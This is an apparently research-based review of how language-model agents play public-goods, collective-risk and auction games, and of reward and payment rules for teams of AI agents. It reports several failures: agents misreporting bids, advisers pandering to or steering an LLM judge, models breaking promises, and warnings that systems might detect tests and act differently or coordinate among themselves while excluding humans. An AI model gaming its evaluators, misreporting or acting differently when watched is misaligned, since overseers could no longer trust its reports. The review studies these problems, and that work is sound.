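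Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with 24 groups of four for each combination of settings. Average contributions rose slightly over the ten rounds at every size. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised the opening contribution more than any other setting. As theory predicts, the 32B model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens. But it hardly ever cut its contribution when the prompt identified a round as the last.

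Agents can respond to one another and still produce a steady average. Suppose each of four agents gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 of what the others gave on average. If all four start at 10, each keeps giving 4 + 6 = 10, as it would if it always gave 10 regardless of the others. If a free-rider replaces one of them, the other three gradually reduce their contributions to about 6.7 each. Teo's 32B model responded in roughly this way when given a figure for the others' average contribution, giving between 0.47 and 0.70 more for each extra token, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Groups of copies may therefore look stable because they contain no free-rider to set off a decline.

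Punishment did not help in either study. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, an agent could give up 1 point to take 3 from another, and final contributions fell in four of the nine models with usable data, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Four of the eleven models were already giving 97 per cent or more without punishment, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions, but that doesn't explain why other models gave less. Teo found that punishment had no effect and that agents sometimes punished contributors.

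These results seem to conflict with the success of the sanctioning group in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment. Their agents could choose whether to join that group, could give rewards as well as punishments, and ran on larger models. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether reasoning models free-ride, because the only reasoning model Bin Tareaf tested completed just one public-goods game.

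### Paying when there is nothing to protect

The clearest evidence from recent commercial models comes from a different game, the collective-risk dilemma, in which players contribute to prevent a shared loss. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses their savings, with a probability stated in the prompt.

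An equal share of the target is 20 units. At a risk of 90 per cent, reaching the target leaves each player with 20 units, while contributing nothing leaves an average of 4. At a risk of 10 per cent, contributing nothing leaves an average of 36, so the group does better on average if nobody contributes. At zero risk, contributing cannot help anybody.

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five providers, choosing models that a company might run in large numbers. Each figure in the table is the average total contributed over ten games in which all six players were copies of the same model. The standard prompt did not state the player's goal. The last three columns show results from a version that told the agent it was in a paid experiment and that only its own final cash payoff mattered.

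| | Standard prompt, zero risk | Own payoff, zero risk | Own payoff, 10% risk | Own payoff, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the standard prompt, four of the five models paid for protection against a risk that didn't exist, so neither fear of loss nor concern for the others can explain their behaviour. The prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach its target, but replacing such phrases with neutral ones changed little. Stating the goal did change behaviour at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave much less at low risk than at high risk. Claude Haiku and Gemini kept paying their full share at 10 per cent risk, which makes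 sense only for an agent that strongly dislikes risk.

When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of the two strategies had the higher average payoff, and they changed their answers as the risk changed. But their contributions under the standard prompt barely changed with the risk.

Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five scripted players who never contributed, which soon made the target impossible to reach. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna then stopped contributing, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each wasted another 11 or 12 units. The prompt showed past contributions but no running total, so addition errors may partly explain this kind of waste.

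Testing Gemini only with copies of itself would also have missed a weakness that appeared in mixed groups. Gemini tended to contribute exactly its share, and groups of six Gemini players reached their target in every game. When Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, replaced one of them, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games.

There is less evidence on the strongest models. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 38 games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Teo reports that cooperation rates in that study differed by a factor of 48 between models, and that models defected in the last round when they knew when the game would end. The small Qwen models in Teo's own experiment did not do this, so conclusions about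 small models may not apply to large ones.

### What the results depend on

Wording affects how much agents contribute, but the effect varies from model to model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a "community project" with "investments" instead of contributions. Llama 3.3's contributions barely changed, while o1-mini's share of very low contributions fell from 69 to 46 per cent, based on a single game. Some prompts come close to recommending cooperation. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) states that the group earns more when contributions are high, but each agent has to work out from the payoff formula provided that contributing a token costs it half a token. High contributions under that prompt would be weak evidence of a general tendency to cooperate.

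Formatting occasionally changes how agents behave. Bin Tareaf found that presenting an agent's persona, the short description of who it should be, as a table instead of a sentence raised one model's public-goods contributions by 21 per cent of the endowment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two options cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Across several games, however, reformatting the same information shifted behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing what agents knew or how they were asked to think, such as by shortening their memories, enlarging the group or giving them different personas, shifted it in 56 of 111. A self-interested persona ended cooperation altogether in two models.

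Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering had almost the same effect, cutting its cooperation by 99 points. This fits the finding that reasoning models contribute less, and it means an operator can produce the change with one line in a prompt. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, so not all reasoning has this effect.

In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues found 22 per cent more overuse when agents could not talk. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount. Adding a selfish newcomer that had not seen the earlier months reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53 to 33 per cent, although in some runs the other agents talked it into taking less. Talk may achieve less when an agent can gain by breaking its word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which includes a public-goods game, reports that leading models easily break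 public promises out of self-interest.

Models have also been trained on text about these games. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tell the agent at the start of the prompt that it is in a public goods game. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), the prompt describes a two-player version without naming it, but one model's reply still identifies it as a classic "Public Goods Game". A model that recognises the game could repeat the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing, or follow the textbook description of people, who start by contributing about half.

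Bin Tareaf tested for this by asking models separately whether they recognised each experiment. Recognition did not predict behaviour. But in a changed version of the prisoner's dilemma, one model, Qwen3-32B, apparently followed a remembered pattern. The new payoffs made cooperation the best choice in every round, and the model always cooperated in the first nine. In the last round it defected 32 per cent of the time, as players often do in the ordinary game, although defecting lowered its payoff.

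The recognition question is the closest these experiments come to testing whether agents behave differently when they know someone is evaluating them. It does not settle the matter, because a model can recognise a famous game without thinking about who is watching. Huynh and colleagues' own-payoff prompt does not settle it either, because it introduces a paid experiment and a selfish goal together, and either could have changed the models' behaviour.

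### Selfishness, correct play or obedience

Researchers disagree about what contributions in these games measure. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues interpret their results as a warning that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating, and suggest that models may need specific training to cooperate. On that view, low contributions reflect a self-interested tendency that would carry over to real work.

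A less worrying reading is that the model has solved the problem it was given. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy in a linear public-goods game, and the rules count only tokens. *CoopEval* points out that games like this have no independent standard of good performance, because an agent's results depend on who else is playing. It can be sensible to give nothing to a group of free-riders and everything to a group that will return the favour.

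A model that free-rides may be trying to follow what seem to be its instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents no explicit goal, but they showed each agent its cumulative payoff and asked it to reason about the best strategy. The sample history in their paper also includes the agent's rank. Within one group, before any rewards or punishments, the agent that contributes least always ranks highest. A model that treated rank as its score would therefore free-ride to follow the prompt, and might contribute everything if its principal asked it to.

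High contributions are just as hard to interpret. In one explanation quoted by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama 3.3 wrote that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, an agent that gives 20 tokens gets less than 5 back. Llama 3.3 also gave possible rewards as a reason, so contributing might still have increased its payoff, but part of its stated reasoning was mistaken. An agent that contributes because it has misread the payoffs could stop as soon as someone corrects it.

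Huynh and colleagues' results count against any single explanation. Claude Haiku and Gemini contributed at zero risk, where contributions could not help the group, but stopped once the prompt gave them a selfish goal, so their earlier contributions did not reflect a firm commitment to the group. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to acting on the stated payoffs. Grok 4.20's contributions look more like a habit than generosity, because it gave nearly everything under every condition in the table.

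A better test would change the multiplier enough to change the right answer. With four agents and 10 units each, the linear game is a dilemma only for multipliers between 1 and 4, so different motives predict different contributions below, inside and above that range:

| What guides the agent | Multiplier 0.8 | Multiplier 1.6 | Multiplier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The group's total | 0 | 10 | 10 |
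| A habit of giving half | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Existing experiments cover only parts of this table. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried multipliers of 1.2 and 2.5, both of which leave a group of seven in a dilemma. Llama 3.3 gave almost the same amount each time, and o1-mini gave less at 2.5 than at 1.6, in single games. Huynh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which contributions stayed the same even when the public good returned nothing, which matches the prediction in the last row.

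Selfishness and obedience can both produce the first row of the table. Telling them apart requires running the middle game with different instructions: maximise your own payoff, maximise the group's total, or no goal. An obedient agent would give 0 when told to maximise its own payoff and 10 when told to maximise the group's total, while an agent with a selfish tendency of its own would hold back even when given the group goal. Huynh and colleagues used only the selfish instruction, and acknowledge that without a group goal they cannot tell whether the models responded to the content of the instruction or to having a clear objective. The experimenter would also need to ask each agent what a contribution would earn it, to avoid mistaking an arithmetic error for a motive.

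An experimenter could test whether the laboratory setting affects how much agents contribute by building the same payoffs into ordinary work. Coding agents could choose between working on their own features and working on a shared test suite, with no mention of tokens, players or a game. If they neglected the tests but contributed generously when the same choice was presented as a public-goods game, laboratory contribution rates would be a poor guide to how they behave at work.

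## Contribution rules designed for language-model agents

Economists designed those games for people, and the experimenters had language models play them instead. Other researchers have written rules specifically for teams of language models. In these teams, a contribution is usually a piece of text, and a person or, often, another model must judge its value.

### A shared answer built in turns

*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) turns question answering into a public-goods game called MAC-SPGG. Several language models work on a question in a fixed order, and the last model's answer is the group's answer. Each model receives either every earlier answer (full observation) or only the one before its own (partial observation). The public good is a good final answer. A model that passes on a careless draft saves effort and still shares the credit if a later model fixes it.

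An evaluator then scores every model's text, and agent i receives

reward = −costᵢ + (ρ / n) × C − P × [C < B] + γ × (cᵢ / B) × C

Here cᵢ is the score of agent i's own text, C is the score of the final answer, B is the pass mark and n is the number of agents. The bracket [C < B] equals 1 if the final answer misses the pass mark and 0 otherwise. Cost can be the amount of text the model processes. The first three terms form a standard threshold game, in which each agent bears its own cost, gets an equal share of the result and loses P if the group fails. The last term adds a bonus for the agent's own score, and this bonus grows with the final score.

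The table uses three agents and the settings from the training runs (ρ = 1.8, γ = 1.5, B = 0.85, P = 1.5). The second agent's scores and costs are invented.

| Second agent | Own score | Cost | Final score | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.71 |
| Coasts, and the last agent repairs the answer | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
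| Coasts, and the group fails | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.8 | −1.04 | −0.48 |

Without the bonus, an agent gains by coasting whenever the last agent can fix the answer. With the bonus, it loses 0.55 by coasting. But the bonus depends on how well the agent's own text scores, not on how much that text helps the next agent. A polished draft that slightly misled the next agent could earn a larger bonus than rough notes that led to a better answer.

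*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the same paper, proves that contributing as much as possible is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof treats contributions as numbers, adds them together and works backward from the last agent. That agent gains more than it loses from each extra unit of quality, so it contributes the maximum. The agent before it can count on this and faces the same calculation, so it also contributes the maximum, and so on back to the first. The penalty has to be large enough that no agent would rather let the group fail.

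The proof assumes that agents maximise their reward, that every answer has some minimum quality because a prompted model always returns something, and that higher quality costs more. It also requires ρ/n, an agent's own share of each unit, to exceed the cost of that unit even at the highest quality. That condition makes the theorem much less interesting, because in the linear game it corresponds to a multiplier above n, which leaves no dilemma to solve.

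A numerical example in the preprint violates the condition. Three agents each contribute between 0 and 1. If a unit costs 1, as in the preprint's welfare calculation, its giver gets back only 0.6 before the bonus, a loss of 0.4. The bonus here is 1.5 per unit multiplied by the previous agent's contribution, so the second agent breaks even when the first gives 0.4 / 1.5 = 0.267. The first agent has no predecessor and earns no bonus, so it gives only 0.267, just enough to get the others to give 1 each.

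The published formula instead ties the bonus to the final score. With the same numbers, every agent, including the first, would earn at least 1.5 per unit whenever the group passed. Free-riding disappears because the designer pays more for each contribution than it costs to make. The reward needs no funding while it is only a number that guides training, but companies that paid one another's agents under this rule would need outside funding.

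### What the reward trained

This reward trains a small neural network attached to each language model, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The network learns to choose six settings for generating text, such as how random the output is and how long it may be. According to Liang and colleagues' preprint, these networks learned by reinforcement on news articles that the agents summarised one after another, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model scoring the summaries. Prompts also steer the models toward the intended behaviour. Better results would therefore show that training on the reward can find good settings, but not that a language model tries harder when offered a share.

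The main team was SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion), in that order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HumanEval (short Python programs), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

| Method | HumanEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone, shown worked examples | 72.6 | 70 | 90 |
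| Qwen3 alone, shown worked examples | 72.0 | 67 | 92 |
| Majority voting | – | 71 | 84 |
| Multi-agent debate | – | 66 | 86 |
| CAMEL (models play assigned roles) | 48.8 | 42 | 88 |
| ECON (a coordinator directs the models) | 70.7 | 64 | 89 |
| MAC-SPGG, partial observation | 67.1 | 75 | 95 |
| MAC-SPGG, full observation | 73.8 | 69 | 93 |

The better version of MAC-SPGG beats every baseline on each test, but the better version varies by test and the leads are small. On HumanEval, the lead over Llama 3.1 alone is two problems out of 164. MMLU was scored on 100 questions, so a lead of four or five points could easily be chance. On SummEval, a test of summaries scored out of 5, the team got 4.73 with full observation and Qwen3 alone got 4.68. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 evaluator also supplied those scores, and its ratings on held-out summaries were off by 0.47 on average.

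Switching the mechanism off gives a clearer contrast. Three copies of Qwen3 working in sequence scored 74 to 77 per cent on GSM8K without it and 94 to 95 per cent with it, and the mixed team improved by 14 to 19 points. However, a single Qwen3 scores 89 per cent without any worked examples, so chaining three copies lowered the score by 12 to 15 points, and the mechanism reversed that loss and added five or six points. The comparisons don't include a team whose settings were trained on the final score alone, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the public-goods reward and how much from tuning itself.

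The order of the agents mattered more than the incentive. The mixed team scored between 61 and 72 per cent on GSM8K when the smallest model went last, and between 90 and 96 per cent in every other order. The theorem shows that the incentive makes the last agent willing to contribute, but no reward can give a weak model the ability to do so.

MAC-SPGG also used less text per task than the other multi-agent methods in Liang and colleagues' comparison, and it used the least under partial observation. Each agent speaks only once and no coordinator has to read everything, so the reduction probably comes from the sequential order rather than the payoffs.

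### Bids in a truthful auction

Agents in MAC-SPGG have no private values to report. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tests whether agents report such values honestly, using a sealed-bid auction for one item. Three copies of a model each learn a private value, such as 40, 65 and 90, and submit a bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is a VCG mechanism, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. A program checks every message against the auction's rules before passing it on.

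| Model | Auctions won by the highest-value bidder | Winning bids equal to the true value | Range of winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75–100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of truthfulness does not automatically hold for language models and depends on which model a company uses. Their results support a narrower claim, because Llama 3.1's false bids changed neither the winner nor the price. A company that watched only the outcomes would not have noticed them. Like the harmless lies in Healy's experiment, they cost the bidder nothing. They would matter if rival bids were closer. A bid of 75 would lose to a rival's bid of 80, and a bid of 100 could win an item worth 90 at a price of 95.

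Llama 4 Scout's perfect record is also hard to interpret. The winning value was apparently 90 every time, so the 30 auctions were close to one problem repeated. A model that copied the number from its prompt without considering the payment rule would have produced the same record. Rerunning the auction with the winner paying its own bid would distinguish copying from following incentives, because a bidder that follows incentives should then bid below 90 rather than copy its value.

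Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of copies bargain over 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good creates 400 units of value, while splitting both goods evenly creates 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. In free conversation, Llama 3.1's agreements averaged 75 per cent and Llama 4 Scout's averaged 76. With a fixed format for offers but no checking program, Scout averaged 84 per cent and Llama 3.1 averaged 76. Turning on the program made results more consistent but changed the averages little, to 83 per cent for Scout and 78 for Llama 3.1.

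In a third task, three agents tried to divide five jobs with different private costs. They succeeded once in 24 attempts, at 52 per cent efficiency. The agents had to agree unanimously on an exact assignment within six rounds, and a coding mistake gave every test condition the same instructions, so the failure is weak evidence about fair division in general.

### Reports written in prose

Bidders in an auction submit numbers, but much of what language-model agents exchange is advice in ordinary prose, and no formula gives its value. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, analyses how to pay for such advice. In one example, a company wants to migrate a production system, and competing AI providers submit written plans with forecasts, evidence and warnings. The company could have one language model choose a provider, decide later whether the work succeeded and set the payment. That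 model would then have the winner's own report in front of it when it judged the winner's work.

Della Penna's alternative, settlement factorization, separates the steps:

1. The system extracts an official record from each report, containing its claims, sources, forecasts and milestones. This record takes the place of the numerical report, and two wordings of the same content should produce the same record.
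2. The company makes its decision using everybody's records.
3. For each adviser, a judge produces a verdict from evidence that the adviser did not write, such as hidden tests, execution logs, a later audit or other advisers' reports.
4. The adviser's payment depends on its record, the decision and that verdict. A written explanation comes afterwards and cannot change the payment.

An adviser can exploit a flawed judge by influencing its verdict or by pandering to its existing bias. Suppose the work succeeds half the time and an adviser earns 1 for correctly predicting the judge's verdict. If a confident report makes the judge 5 percentage points more likely to find success, the adviser gains 0.05 by predicting success whatever it believes. If the judge instead leans toward success by 5 points regardless of the report, predicting success is right 55 per cent of the time and predicting failure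 45 per cent, so the adviser gains 0.10 by predicting success rather than failure.

Della Penna measures both flaws with a quantity called leakage, written ε. For a yes-or-no verdict, it is the largest gap between the chance of a "yes" from the actual judge and from a reference judge that the adviser's report cannot reach. It is 0.05 in both cases above. Honest advice is the best choice if

m > D + 2Lε

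where m is how much more honesty earns than the best lie under the reference judge, D is the most the adviser could gain from the decision itself, for instance by winning the contract, and L is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment. The example of pandering shows that the factor of 2 cannot be reduced.

The table applies the condition to an adviser with D = 2.5, first at modest payments and then at payments ten times as large.

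| Leakage ε | Payment range L | Advantage of honesty m | Advantage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 30 | 42.5 |

Higher payments outweigh the adviser's interest in the contract when leakage is low, but they make the shortfall worse when leakage is high, because the reward for fooling the judge grows as fast as the reward for honesty. Random audits work better. In the bottom row, honesty is the best choice if the reference judge settles a random 32 per cent of payments and nothing in the report can affect which ones.

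Della Penna shows that a company without a reference judge can always construct one by running the same judge on a substitute report drawn at random. The leakage measured this way is at most twice what the best possible reference would give. The method tests whether the report affects the verdict, so it would miss a bias that the judge applies to every report, because that bias would appear in both runs.

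A further weakness of paying every adviser according to the group's shared decision is that one report rarely changes the majority, so honesty adds little to an adviser's payment. If each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, honesty adds at most about 10 per cent of the payment range with 11 advisers on a question, and at most 0.14 per cent with 51. If the payment instead depends on agreeing with the majority of the other advisers, honesty adds 32 per cent with 11 advisers and almost 40 per cent with 51.

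Separating the judge from the report does not help when the advice determines what evidence will exist. If the company hires one provider, nobody learns how its rivals would have performed, so an adviser can steer the company toward the option whose result is easiest to predict. The remedies Della Penna lists, such as occasionally choosing at random, also have drawbacks.

MAC-SPGG doesn't meet this standard whenever a language model does the scoring, because each agent's bonus depends on an evaluator that reads the agent's own text. Della Penna's results are worst-case theorems, so we can't tell from them how much the agents in MAC-SPGG actually exploited their evaluator. Agents would have much less opportunity to exploit tests that run their code.

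### A model that rewrites the rules

A language model can also act as the designer. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, made one copy of Gemma 3 the designer in two-player games. It could read both players' private information, add statements to one or both players' instructions and change how many rounds of messages they exchanged, but it could not change the payoffs.

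In Chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and in each of the two equilibria one player stays and the other swerves. The players often failed to reach either equilibrium, even after several rounds of sensible conversation. A designer that hadn't been fine-tuned didn't solve the problem. After Huh and Mohapatra fine-tuned both the designer and the players, the players always reached an equilibrium, with only minor additions to their instructions.

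Standard theory can explain this result. If each player expects the other to follow a statement such as "A stays and B swerves", neither has a reason to deviate, so the designer only has to tell them which equilibrium to aim for. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant whatever the designer announces. Huh and Mohapatra told one player to aim for the equilibrium and the other for an efficient outcome. Fine-tuning alone moved the pair toward mutual defection, but adding an optimised designer produced the outcome with the highest payoff for both. The players reached similar outcomes without a designer when each knew the other's objective.

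Since the payoffs stayed the same, the text must have changed what the players did. An economist would call this persuasion or instruction, not mechanism design. Using text can be cheaper than paying agents to cooperate, but another company's agent might ignore the designer's text or have conflicting instructions from its principal.

The same sensitivity to text can undermine a payoff rule. The equilibrium proof for MAC-SPGG represents an earlier contribution as a quantity, but the next agent reads it as prose. If a draft says the problem is solved, the next agent might stop checking, however large the bonus for a higher score. Extracting an official record from each contribution would remove some of this influence, but also some of the reasoning that makes a draft useful. Della Penna compares the extraction to security systems that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does.

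### Copies as rivals, peers and judges

Game theory usually allows for players who know one another's payoffs and reason equally well. An opponent with a copy of a model can also study its habits in advance. Huh and Mohapatra demonstrated this by fine-tuning one copy of Gemma 3 to play Matching Pennies against a fixed copy without that training. In this game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a player that chooses at random cannot lose on average. The fine-tuned copy still earned significantly more than the fixed one. Anyone could download an open-weight model and practise against it in the same way before meeting it in an auction or negotiation.

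An adviser that shares weights with the judge can pander more easily. Della Penna cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour text they recognise as their own, so an adviser built on the judge's model may benefit even without optimising for the judge's approval. If the reference judge also runs on that model, both judges share the preference, so the measured leakage can be zero.

Copies also weaken payment by agreement with peers, which works well only when the advisers' errors are independent. Suppose all the advisers are copies that make the same first guess, which is right 70 per cent of the time. An adviser that repeats this guess always agrees with the others and gets paid. One that checks the facts and finds the truth goes unpaid 30 per cent of the time, when the others are wrong. Leakage is zero in both cases, because no adviser's report affects its own verdict. Peers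 built on other models would help if they made different mistakes, and hidden tests would avoid the problem wherever the work can be tested.

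## Instructing several AI systems at once

A person who runs all the agents herself can often skip the payments and tell them what to do. In 2020, Critch and Krueger argued that instructing several agents is a different problem from instructing one well. Each agent has to serve the person instructing it, but the agents also need some way to work together without interfering with one another.

Suppose two agents share a program with two bugs. Fixing bug A is worth 6 to their principal and fixing bug B is worth 4. Each agent has time to fix one bug, and a second fix of the same bug adds nothing. For an agent working alone, the best instruction is "fix the bug that matters most". If both agents get that instruction and follow it perfectly, they both fix A, and the principal gets only 6. She would get 10 by assigning one bug to each. Both agents understood her, shared her goal and did competent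 work, but she had instructed each one as if it were working alone.

The principal could assign every job herself, but not with fifty agents working overnight. Critch and Krueger suggest a coordinator, a unit that can send messages to the other units but can't act on the world directly. The principal might then treat the whole group as one system and instruct only the coordinator, but the coordinator would still have to instruct the other units. Critch and Krueger think that treating the group as one agent hides the work of dividing up responsibilities and deciding how much freedom each unit should have. They count systems as separate when each can pass far more information between its own parts than to the others, so a coordinator will rarely know everything its workers know.

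### A model of agents with one goal

Critch and Krueger describe such problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs, a model that Daniel Bernstein and colleagues introduced in 2002. "Partially observable" means that each agent sees only part of the situation, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agents' actions.

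| Part of the model | Two coding agents |
|---|---|
| States | Which bugs exist and which are fixed |
| A set of actions for each agent | Fix A, fix B, send a message |
| Probabilities of moving between states | How likely a fix is to work |
| Observations for each agent | The files and messages that agent can see |
| One reward for the whole group | 6 for fixing A, 4 for fixing B |
| Number of steps | One working session |

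Each agent has a policy πᵢ, which picks an action using only that agent's own past observations. The task is to

choose π₁, π₂, …, πₙ together to maximise the expected sum of the group's rewards

Agents can't free-ride in this model, because none of them has a private payoff. The problem is still hard because each agent has to act without seeing what the others see. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and receive one of two signals between steps. Over three steps, each agent has 128 possible policies, which makes 16,384 pairs of policies. Over five steps, there are more than four billion billion pairs.

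A designer who owns all the agents can train them together and build a division of labour into their policies before they start work. If the agents learn separately, each has to adapt to partners that are changing too. Critch and Krueger reviewed work on both approaches and found no method that worked in every setting and no rigorous theory of how coordination ought to work. They would like an equivalent of utility theory for groups that also covers messages and norms. A norm here is a limit on what an individual agent may do, such as "Claim a bug before you start on it", that applies even when breaking it would seem to serve the goal, so that the group keeps working.

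The Dec-POMDP also assumes that somebody has already written down the reward. A person instructing language models usually has to convey it in words, and the agents may understand those words differently. Critch and Krueger mention variants in which the reward is uncertain, which are closer to that situation.

### Copies, overseers and descendants

Critch and Krueger propose four lines of research on instructing groups. One is to make systems aware that they may have copies, which they call self-indication uncertainty. If the two coding agents are copies with the same information and they reason deterministically, both will choose the same bug. An agent that knows this can choose at random instead. If each agent fixes A with probability 0.6, the principal gets 7.6 on average, the most that two agents with identical policies can achieve here without exchanging messages. Neither agent could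 then do better by changing its own choice, since fixing either bug would add 2.4 on average (6 × 0.4 for A, 4 × 0.6 for B).

Numbering the copies and giving them a rule for which copy takes which bug would restore the full 10, so awareness of copies is most useful when nobody has assigned roles. Critch and Krueger also warn that a system able to reason about which copy it is might infer whether it is being tested, and behave differently during tests.

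Another proposal is to have systems learn general cooperative ethics, such as reciprocity or loyalty to the people who allowed them to exist. Critch and Krueger give the example of a person who refuses to do something because it would be bad if everyone did it. That principle alone doesn't help the coding agents, because they need to make different choices, and it would be bad if everyone fixed A and worse if everyone fixed B. Learned cooperation could also work better between machines than between machines and people. Critch and Krueger worry that AI systems might then trade and plan with one another and leave humans out.

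Critch and Krueger's third proposal puts people inside the hierarchy. Lower-level systems send questions upward when they are unsure, and humans answer at most levels instead of only at the top. Existing laws and habits of accountability suit organisations of this kind. However, it is easy to underestimate the number of people this requires. If every supervisor oversees ten units, 1,000 workers need 111 supervisors, so an operator who wants a person in every supervising position needs 111 people instead of one. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that institutions may leave people out to work faster or to avoid accountability.

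The fourth is purpose inheritance. A system has a heritable purpose if its own actions and the combined actions of every system it creates both serve that purpose. A system can create another by deliberately designing it, by being used as a tool to build it, or by accident. Researchers could either prevent systems from creating others or find ways to guarantee that the purpose passes on. When Critch and Krueger wrote, neither "creating a descendant" nor "heritable purpose" had an adequate technical definition. Agents now routinely start other agents, so researchers can measure how well a purpose passes on without waiting for those definitions.

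Even "stop when told" can be a poor instruction for a group. Critch and Krueger point out that a hospital can manage when one doctor takes a sick day but not when all of them do. A partial shutdown can also be dangerous, because a normally safe take-off becomes very unsafe if the air traffic controllers have stopped work but the pilot has not.

### Rewards for repairing the test suite

For agents that learn from rewards, the choice of reward functions largely as an instruction. For example, four coding agents might share a broken test suite. An agent that repairs it gives up 3 points' worth of its own work, and the repair gives each of the four agents 2 points. The repairing agent therefore loses 1 point overall, while the group gains 4 × 2 − 3 = 5 points.

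A designer could score the agent on its own task, on the group's total (a team reward), or on the group's total minus what that total would have been without the agent's contribution (a difference reward). The table assumes that the other agents' work adds 10 points to the total in a good round and subtracts 10 in a bad one.

| Reward | If the agent repairs | If it doesn't | Gain from repairing |
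|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Team, good round | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Team, bad round | −5 | −10 | 5 |
| Difference, any round | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A team reward gives the right incentive, but a learner may take a long time to detect it. An agent that repairs the suite in a bad round and does nothing in a good one gets −5 and then 10, so repairing looks 15 points worse. More rounds would correct this error, but adding agents would increase the variation unrelated to the repair. The difference reward removes this variation because the other agents' work appears in both totals and cancels out.

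In symbols, agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions without agent i's contribution)

where G is the group's total. As in a Groves mechanism, agent i can't affect the second term, so it can raise its own reward only by raising the group's total.

An agent's payoff under Clarke's rule has the same form:

payoff = everyone's welfare − the others' welfare under the decision they would have made without agent i

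In the earlier three-agent project, total welfare was 3, and the others would have had 0 without A, 5 without B and 8 without C. Subtracting each of these from 3 gives the same payoffs as before, +3 for A, −2 for B and −5 for C.

The baselines differ, though, because Clarke's rule makes a new decision from the other agents' reports, while a difference reward holds their actions fixed. If agent 2 would have repaired the suite had agent 1 not done so, the difference reward still gives agent 1 the full 5. A baseline that let agent 2 make the repair would give the other three agents a total of 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, so agent 1's reward would be 5 − 3 = 2, equal to its own benefit from a working suite.

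Difference rewards also leave part of the coordination problem unsolved. If two agents notice the broken suite at once, each expects to earn 5 by repairing it. Both do so, and each gets a difference reward of −3 because the other's repair would have been enough. Next time both may hold back, and the suite stays broken. Each reward was accurate given what the other agent did, but someone still has to decide which agent does the repair.

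The designer must also be able to work out what would have happened without each agent. In a simulation, this can take one extra run per agent. It's much harder when agents have spent a week editing one another's prose.

### Several principals

With one principal, "the group's total" means whatever she values, but several principals first have to agree on what to add up. Critch and Krueger suggest that a system shared by several principals could model how a committee reaches decisions, help settle disagreements about facts, and look for plans that everyone accepts even if they still disagree. Committee members also need to be able to state their disagreements without regretting it later, which Critch and Krueger compare to honest bidding in a VCG auction.

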